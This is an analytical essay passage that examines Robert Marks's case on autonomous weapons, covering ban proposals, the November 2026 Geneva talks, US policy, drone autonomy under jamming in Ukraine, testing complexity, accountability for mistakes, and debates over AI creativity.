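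Autonomous weapons are less suited to a ban than any of these. They are about as hard to inspect for as biological weapons, and armies value them more than they valued blinding lasers. A treaty that bans possession and relies on inspectors to enforce it therefore seems unlikely to work. The mine ban suggests that under a weaker treaty, most countries might comply, a few powerful ones might stay out, and fewer people might die where the members fight.

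### What would a ban forbid?

Walsh had helped publish the July 2015 open letter that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk signed. In a February 2019 Mind Matters post, *Why we can't just ban killer robots*, Marks wrote that the signatories were demanding a ban on all autonomous weapons. They had asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control." Many ban supporters want the law to require meaningful human control, which means that humans know enough about each attack, and have enough authority over it, for someone to be answerable. Marks's later book drops the mistake and describes the letter only as a warning about lethal AI.

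Because of this difference, many of Marks's best examples fall outside the dispute. He argues that only a computer can react in time to a mass of supersonic missiles, but the signatories did not object to automatic missile defences. Galliott had cited a similar case, the Phalanx gun that the Australian navy uses to shoot down incoming missiles, and Walsh replied that it "completely misses the point" because the Phalanx is defensive. The letter also expressly excluded remotely piloted drones, so it would not have covered the Connecticut teenager's drone either.

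Galliott had also claimed that no robot can really kill without human intervention. Walsh pointed to a South Korean sentry gun, the Samsung SGR-A1, which he said had an automatic mode and could find and kill people four kilometres away. Others dispute that account of the gun, but Marks agrees with Walsh that autonomous weapons already exist. He cites the Israeli Harpy as an example and infers that it is too late to ban them. Walsh thought their existence was irrelevant to whether they could be banned, since countries had owned mines and blinding lasers before banning those.

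Walsh's main complaint was that Galliott never said where an AI arms race would end. Marks tries to answer that by describing a temporary standoff and an endless series of countermeasures, which would not have reassured Walsh.

The word "offensive" is also a problem, since the same drone can often be used for both offense and defense, and the movement no longer relies on the word much. Stop Killer Robots now wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that nobody can meaningfully control. It would regulate the rest, for instance by limiting what they may attack, over how large an area and for how long. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) proposed a treaty built around meaningful human control, using earlier treaties as models.

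Under rules like these, a ship could still defend itself automatically against missiles. The Harpy attacks radar stations, so it might be legal if its users kept it to a small area for a short time. Two swarms could fight each other as long as they only destroyed machines. Marks also gives the example of an armed robot that hunts enemy fighters through a cave after losing its radio link. That robot would be illegal if it chose its human targets itself. Marks and the campaign disagree about it, but they disagree about much less than the phrase "killer robots" suggests. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* makes a related case against the "ban or bust" mentality.

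Marks's objection about cheating still applies to the narrower treaty, because a Harpy with a one-hour limit looks exactly like a Harpy without one. The treaty's central standard, "meaningful human control," is also vague. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) blamed the word "meaningful" for much of the failure in Geneva, because negotiations depend on precise terms. Governments that can't agree on what the standard requires can easily claim to meet it.

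### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do next. Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to begin by the end of the year, and seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) formally proposed starting them. On the third day the Red Cross published a statement, ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), urging governments to act now to preserve meaningful human control.

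Support had grown a good deal since Marks wrote. He had counted 28 governments in favour of a ban. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a government can want a binding treaty that regulates more than it prohibits.

The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to a Reuters report in The News International, *'Killer robots'* (2026). Russia's objection to the rules of procedure also forced the chair to cancel some of the formal meetings. Under the consensus rule, any one of the 128 members could block a proposal. The delegates argued over a few words through the final night and finished at about four on Saturday morning.

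Nations at UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not settle whether it would be binding, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called this a significant achievement. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, said the delay put civilians at risk. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse."

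After more than ten years of talks, the countries with the most advanced weapons had accepted no limits, and Marks could fairly say that he predicted this. But he expects dishonest governments to sign a treaty and break it, whereas Russia openly opposed binding rules and delayed the talks with procedural objections. It would have had little reason to do so if it could sign a treaty and ignore it without consequence. The United States, Marks's own country, also opposed binding rules. It would count as "honorable" in his sense, so he should expect it to comply with a treaty it signed.

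Some observers now want to negotiate outside the convention, so that no single country has a veto. Supporters of the mine ban did this in the 1990s and quickly got a strong treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not join.

### Whom has protest held back?

Mind Matters introduced Marks's op-ed with the claim that opposition to killer robots "mainly affects the decisions of the United States." The wording is the site's, but the claim fits his argument. American engineers can publicly refuse military work, which would be a serious risk for engineers in China. This difference doesn't establish whether such refusals have slowed the American military.

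Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis programme, is an obvious test. The company pulled out in 2018 after more than 3,000 of its employees protested, but the Pentagon carried on with other contractors and the programme grew. Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* reports that American forces tried Maven out in the war in Ukraine, which one general called its "laboratory," and then used it on a large scale in the war with Iran. In 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

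The Pentagon had already adopted some self-restraint when the campaign publicly launched in 2013. Directive 3000.09, from November 2012, requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It has never prohibited autonomous weapons. Senior officials must review certain kinds before development and again before use, but the Pentagon can waive the review. As of 2019 nobody had used the waiver, according to Breaking Defense's *Should We Ban Killer Robots* (2019), and officials had been saying for years that a human would always stay in the loop, though the directive doesn't promise that.

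The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, and that version was still in force in early 2026. Because it is department policy, a defense secretary can change it without asking Congress. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called on Congress to require a minimum of human involvement by law. By then the Secretary of War was demanding that the armed forces adopt AI at "wartime speed."

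The Pentagon's clash with Anthropic in February 2026 is the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that domestic opposition restrains the United States. Anthropic makes the AI model Claude, which analysts were using inside the Maven system. The company would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. It said current models were too unreliable for such weapons, which is close to Marks's view that AI lacks common sense. President Trump ordered the government to phase out Anthropic's products within six months. According to Vision of Humanity, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk on 4 March, the first time it had done this to an American firm. Meanwhile, Anthropic's competitor OpenAI had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

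An American company was thus free to refuse, but the government punished it and turned to others. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discussed fully autonomous weapons that the United States was already testing. Marks had asked in his op-ed whether anyone doubted that Iran would use AI weapons against America if it could. When war came in 2026, American forces used some of their own new autonomous weapons against Iran, according to the Council on Foreign Relations panel *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*. Journalists use "autonomous" loosely, so this doesn't establish that any of these weapons chose their own targets.

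Trump and Xi Jinping also discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. The Chinese account was vaguer and referred to keeping AI "always under human control." In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden had agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. An unwritten promise is even harder to verify than a treaty, but Xi has now twice endorsed human control in talks with an American president, and it is not obvious why he would do so if Marks's account of America's rivals is right.

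## How much autonomy does Marks accept, and who answers for mistakes?

Marks wants a human to supervise lethal AI whenever possible, but he accepts a weapon acting alone in three situations: when it has to react faster than a person can, when there are too many attackers for an operator to deal with, and when the operator can't communicate with it. He compares the second to the 1978 arcade game *Space Invaders*, where the first aliens move slowly enough for the player to aim at each one, but later waves come so fast that the player can only spray bullets. In the third, an enemy may be jamming the radio link, or rock or seawater may be blocking it. Even a working link can be dangerous, because the enemy can trace the signal and destroy the control centre.

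These exceptions are broad. Marks expects an enemy to try jamming, so the third exception could apply most of the time in a war against a capable enemy. Commanders can also make supervision impossible by sending out more weapons than anyone can watch. The American military did this in an exercise south of Seattle in August 2020, when several dozen drones and tanklike robots searched for terrorists among some buildings. According to Mind Matters' *Marks: We Can't Do Without Autonomous Killer Robots in Combat* (2021), no operator could watch them all closely, so the robots had instructions to find and eliminate enemies when necessary.

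### How his emphasis changed

Marks sounded more comfortable with autonomy over time. In his February 2019 Mind Matters post, he compared autonomous weapons to nuclear warheads and wrote that America needed them to counter an enemy's "while avoiding its use ourselves." But he was already making exceptions, because he also listed fast attacks, jamming, caves and deep water in that post as reasons for autonomy.

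On the ITIF podcast in August 2020, Marks discussed the American drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani that January. He said that if Iran had jammed the link to the drone, letting it continue on its own would probably have been unwise, and canceling the mission would have been the wise choice. He limited this advice to the Soleimani case, and in the same conversation he rejected the idea of drawing a line at autonomy.

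In May 2021, Marks told Mind Matters that "the danger is not in the autonomy" but in whether a weapon does what its designers intended "and no more." This standard is weaker than the book's, because a weapon could meet it without human supervision. Autonomy still adds danger under this standard, because nobody can step in when the weapon does something its designers didn't intend.

### Jamming in Ukraine

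Evidence from the war in Ukraine supports Marks's point about jamming. In *Artificial Intelligence's Growing Role in Modern Warfare*, written for the US Army War College, Kirichenko (2025) reported that drones were causing 70 to 80 percent of battlefield casualties and that both armies were installing targeting software on drones so they could still strike when jammed. Volunteers could add the software to a drone for as little as $25, and it had raised the accuracy of small piloted drones from 30–50 percent to around 80 percent.

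The software did not always work. Large numbers of cheap "build-your-own" kits reached the front in 2024 and quickly failed, which the head of a Ukrainian robotics company blamed on poor training. Both sides had also learned to beat jamming without autonomy by steering drones through a fibre-optic cable, although countermeasures were being developed.

Much of this software takes over only for the last stretch of the flight, after a pilot has picked the target. Such a drone is semiautonomous by Marks's definitions because a human decided on the attack. Two Ukrainian drone operators told Kirichenko they wanted humans to keep making that decision. The accuracy figures are therefore good evidence that software can finish an attack after the link fails, but they don't show how well it would choose targets.

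### Why trained systems fail

Marks's engineering warnings are the best part of his book. A neural network can handle a new case only if the case resembles its training examples. Marks calls a problem "AI ergodic" when past data can be used to forecast unseen cases. Mathematicians use "ergodic" in several other senses.

Mind Matters' *The Secret Ingredient for AI* (2023) explains the idea with the example of a power company that trains a network on years of records to predict Tuesday's electricity use from Monday's consumption and Tuesday's forecast temperature. The network works well for most Tuesdays because they are alike, but badly for Thanksgiving, when many people turn on the oven at about the same time and there are few earlier Thanksgivings to learn from.

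Fixed rules are not enough to make a problem AI ergodic. A roulette wheel works the same way on every spin, but earlier spins don't help predict the next one. Past data is also not much use once the subject itself has changed. In the book, Marks gives the example of an AI that has learned to recognise caterpillars and then has to track the butterflies they become.

A network can also learn the wrong thing from good data. One network meant to tell wolves from dogs had learned to look for snow in the background. In war, an enemy will cause such mistakes on purpose. The Allies used inflatable tanks to fool German reconnaissance aircraft, and protesters in Hong Kong shone pocket lasers into cameras to defeat facial recognition. An army that knows what data its opponent's AI was trained on can fool it by showing it something different.

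Jules Hurst gives a similar warning in Modern War Institute's *The Autonomy Papers* (2025). He cites a Google program that recognised vehicles on the road but made startling errors when the vehicles were upside down. He would let software that identifies objects run unsupervised only if its mistakes would do little harm compared with its benefits, the harm were reversible, or an operator could limit the risk. Killing the wrong person is irreversible, so his rule would exclude some weapons that Marks would allow.

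The Mind Matters article says that the battlefield is not AI ergodic. That is too sweeping, since trained software works on Ukrainian drones, and some military tasks change much less than others. A radar station can be identified by its beam in any war, but a man with a rifle may be a soldier, a policeman or a farmer.

Marks would let a weapon act alone when the enemy has cut its link to its operator. But an enemy who is jamming radio signals is probably also using decoys and disguises, which Marks himself says trained systems handle worst. The operator would lose control just when the weapon most needed correcting. Marks's answer is to give weapons narrow missions, test them thoroughly, and develop countermeasures when the enemy finds a weakness.

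### Complexity and testing

Marks prefers narrow missions because, he argues, the number of situations a system may face grows exponentially as its complexity grows linearly. He told Mind Matters that he once vetoed a phone-operated lock for his family's front door because too much could go wrong with it. *Exponential Contingency Explosion* (Haug, Marks and Dembski, 2022) made the claim about exponential growth more precise by measuring complexity in terms of a system's sensors and the number of environments it works in.

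For example, a weapon's behaviour might depend on 20 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it is dark and whether the target is moving. If all 20 act together, there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible cases, and each extra condition doubles the number. If the designers instead split the job into two separate modes that depend on 10 conditions each, each mode has 2^10, or 1,024, cases, for a total of 2,048. At one test per second, the first design would take about 12 days to test and the second about 34 minutes.

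Marks calls the first kind of design conjunctive and the second disjunctive. He recommends disjunctive designs for weapons with more than one mission, and cites Aegis, the naval defence system, whose operators choose from a list of narrow actions.

Counting combinations overstates the problem somewhat, because many of them make no difference to what a weapon does, and engineers can test a sample. But a sample may miss the one case that matters, and an enemy will be looking for it. Separate modes help only if someone picks the right one. Once the enemy has jammed the link, the weapon must either stay in its launch mode or choose a new one itself, and letting it choose brings back much of the complexity that the designers removed.

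Autonomous weapons are also harder to test than autonomous cars, which engineers can drive for many miles with a human ready to take over and hardly anyone trying to make them crash. Marks observes that "there are not a lot of wars available" for testing weapons. The war in Ukraine has since created an opportunity to test them. Kirichenko writes that one Ukrainian non-profit has collected two million hours of video from drone crews to train AI. This video is a great help for fighting on that front, but it may be less useful in a naval war over Taiwan.

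Marks thinks AI cannot take over the testing. He cites a 1953 theorem by the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice, which implies that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way. That implication is true, but it doesn't prevent software from checking one particular weapon's code.

Marks's remedies work well for some weapons and badly for others. A ship's missile defence has a narrow job, and its makers can fire plenty of test missiles at it. A robot hunting enemy fighters through a cave has to tell them from people who are hiding, wounded or trying to surrender, and no short list of modes covers all those cases. If the robot loses its link, the better course is to call off the attack, as Marks recommended in the Soleimani case. A countermeasure developed after the robot has killed people by mistake can at most prevent later deaths.

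### Who answers for a mistake?

Marks holds the programmer, the testers and the user responsible for what a weapon does. In the 2022 Mind Matters interview, he said that engineers must deliver a system that does what the customer asked and no more, and that a commander must then decide whether to use it in the circumstances. In his book, he adds that if a weapon does something unexpected and nobody was careless or stupid, "it is called an accident. And accidents happen."

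Critics object that this can leave nobody responsible for a death. Human Rights Watch argued in *Mind the Gap* (2015) that commanders, operators, programmers and manufacturers would all probably escape liability for what a fully autonomous weapon did. Peter Asaro, who co-founded an organisation for robot arms control, wants to draw a moral line at machines that decide to kill without "supervision or meaningful human control." Marks quoted Asaro in his 2019 post and replied that such weapons were too easy to build, which doesn't address who would be responsible for them.

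The legal difficulty is that war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. Bo (2025) explains in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that if nobody meant the weapon to hit civilians or knew that it would, the deaths fall outside the definition. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller replies that this is already true of ordinary weapons. A soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank has not committed a war crime, and neither has one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. Heller would worry only if autonomous weapons made the accountability gap larger.

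Bo accepts that the gap exists but doesn't think the law has to tolerate it. AI adds data labellers, programmers and testers to a process in which everyone can already blame someone else. She expects prosecutors to pay more attention to failures of supervision and risks that people should have foreseen. When she wrote, nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an AI targeting system. Aviation is a discouraging precedent because pilots have tended to get the blame even as automation took over more of the flying.

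Marks's argument about complexity suggests that the gap would grow. If the number of possible situations rises exponentially with complexity, unforeseen errors will be common in complex weapons, and many of those errors will be accidents by his definition. He could avoid this problem by saying that anyone who launches a weapon too complex to test is careless. That would fit the rest of his book and give commanders a good reason to prefer simple weapons, but he doesn't say it.

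### Is machine killing wrong even when it is accurate?

Some critics would object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons never made a mistake. Schwarz and Renic (2025) argue in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* that killing is morally serious and that only someone who understands what it means should decide to do it. A machine does not understand the value of a life or "the horrors of a violent death." On this view, a machine's decision to kill wrongs even an enemy soldier whom a human could lawfully have shot.

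They were answering a 2023 article by Heller, who replied in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). He proposes that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a particular kind of combat only if the weapon can obey the laws of war at least as well as human soldiers. He thinks machines may soon meet this test in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in cities. He asks what the moral objection is to using a machine that would kill fewer civilians. He adds that if machines can't meet the test, he will happily join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

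Schwarz and Renic doubt that machines will meet it. They point out that Heller's earlier article relied on a company's claim of 94.78 percent accuracy in recognising objects, and on a promotional video for a scanner that finds concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls. Heller concedes that company claims need "a large grain of salt," but replies that human soldiers are also biased and make many mistakes. Soldiers can't train under a realistic fear of death, and machines don't need to because they feel no fear in battle.

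Heller's moral argument is stronger. Anyone who rejects a weapon that really would spare civilians has to accept the extra deaths, and Schwarz and Renic don't explain why the victims should bear that harm. But it is hard in practice to compare a weapon's record with that of humans. Bo notes that there are few statistics on how often humans attack the wrong target, so a government could easily claim that its weapon does better.

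Marks reasons much like Heller about self-driving cars, which he thinks people might adopt once they kill significantly fewer people than human drivers do. He doesn't apply this standard to weapons. His exceptions depend on whether a person can control the weapon, while Heller's test depends on whether the machine can do the job lawfully. Jamming a drone's link can prevent human control, but it doesn't make the drone better at telling fighters from civilians. Marks's rule would be much safer if it included Heller's test as a second condition.

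### Will AI never be creative?

Marks dismisses the fear of losing control of AI because he believes programs will never be creative or write smarter AI. He repeated in *Non-Computable You* (2022) that AI will never have certain powers, "no matter what." Some of his evidence was soon outdated. In 2020 he told ITIF that AI could solve puzzles about ambiguous sentences only about half the time, but within a few years language models were solving most of them.

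His own centre's news site, Mind Matters, later proposed a much harder test. Its unsigned August 2025 article *Is AI Truly Creative?* said sceptics would have to concede the point once an AI solved a long-standing mathematical problem without human guidance.

AI passed this test within a year. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old geometry problem. An OpenAI researcher said in The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) that the solution came from a general model without human input. That August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) still judged AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians," but credited them with "stunning" results at the level of PhD researchers. Marks could reply that mathematics, like Go, has fixed rules and war doesn't. That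 may be right, but it is a much narrower claim than saying AI will never be creative.

Marks's claim that AI will never write smarter AI rests on the same belief. In the book he calls the idea "fanciful" because it assumes that AI can be creative. The fact that AI solved a geometry problem doesn't prove that it can design better AI, but it undermines his reason for ruling that out.

Marks's confidence that people will stay in control depends on this. His view of responsibility partly depends on it too, because it is harder to hold programmers responsible for a plan that their program devised and they could not have foreseen. His arguments about rivals, treaties and deterrence don't depend on it, and neither does his case for fast automatic defences.

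A weapon can also get out of control without being creative, as one of Marks's own examples shows. German submarines in the Second World War fired torpedoes that steered towards engine noise. A torpedo could detect the submarine that had launched it, turn round and blow it up, so crews began switching off their engines after firing.
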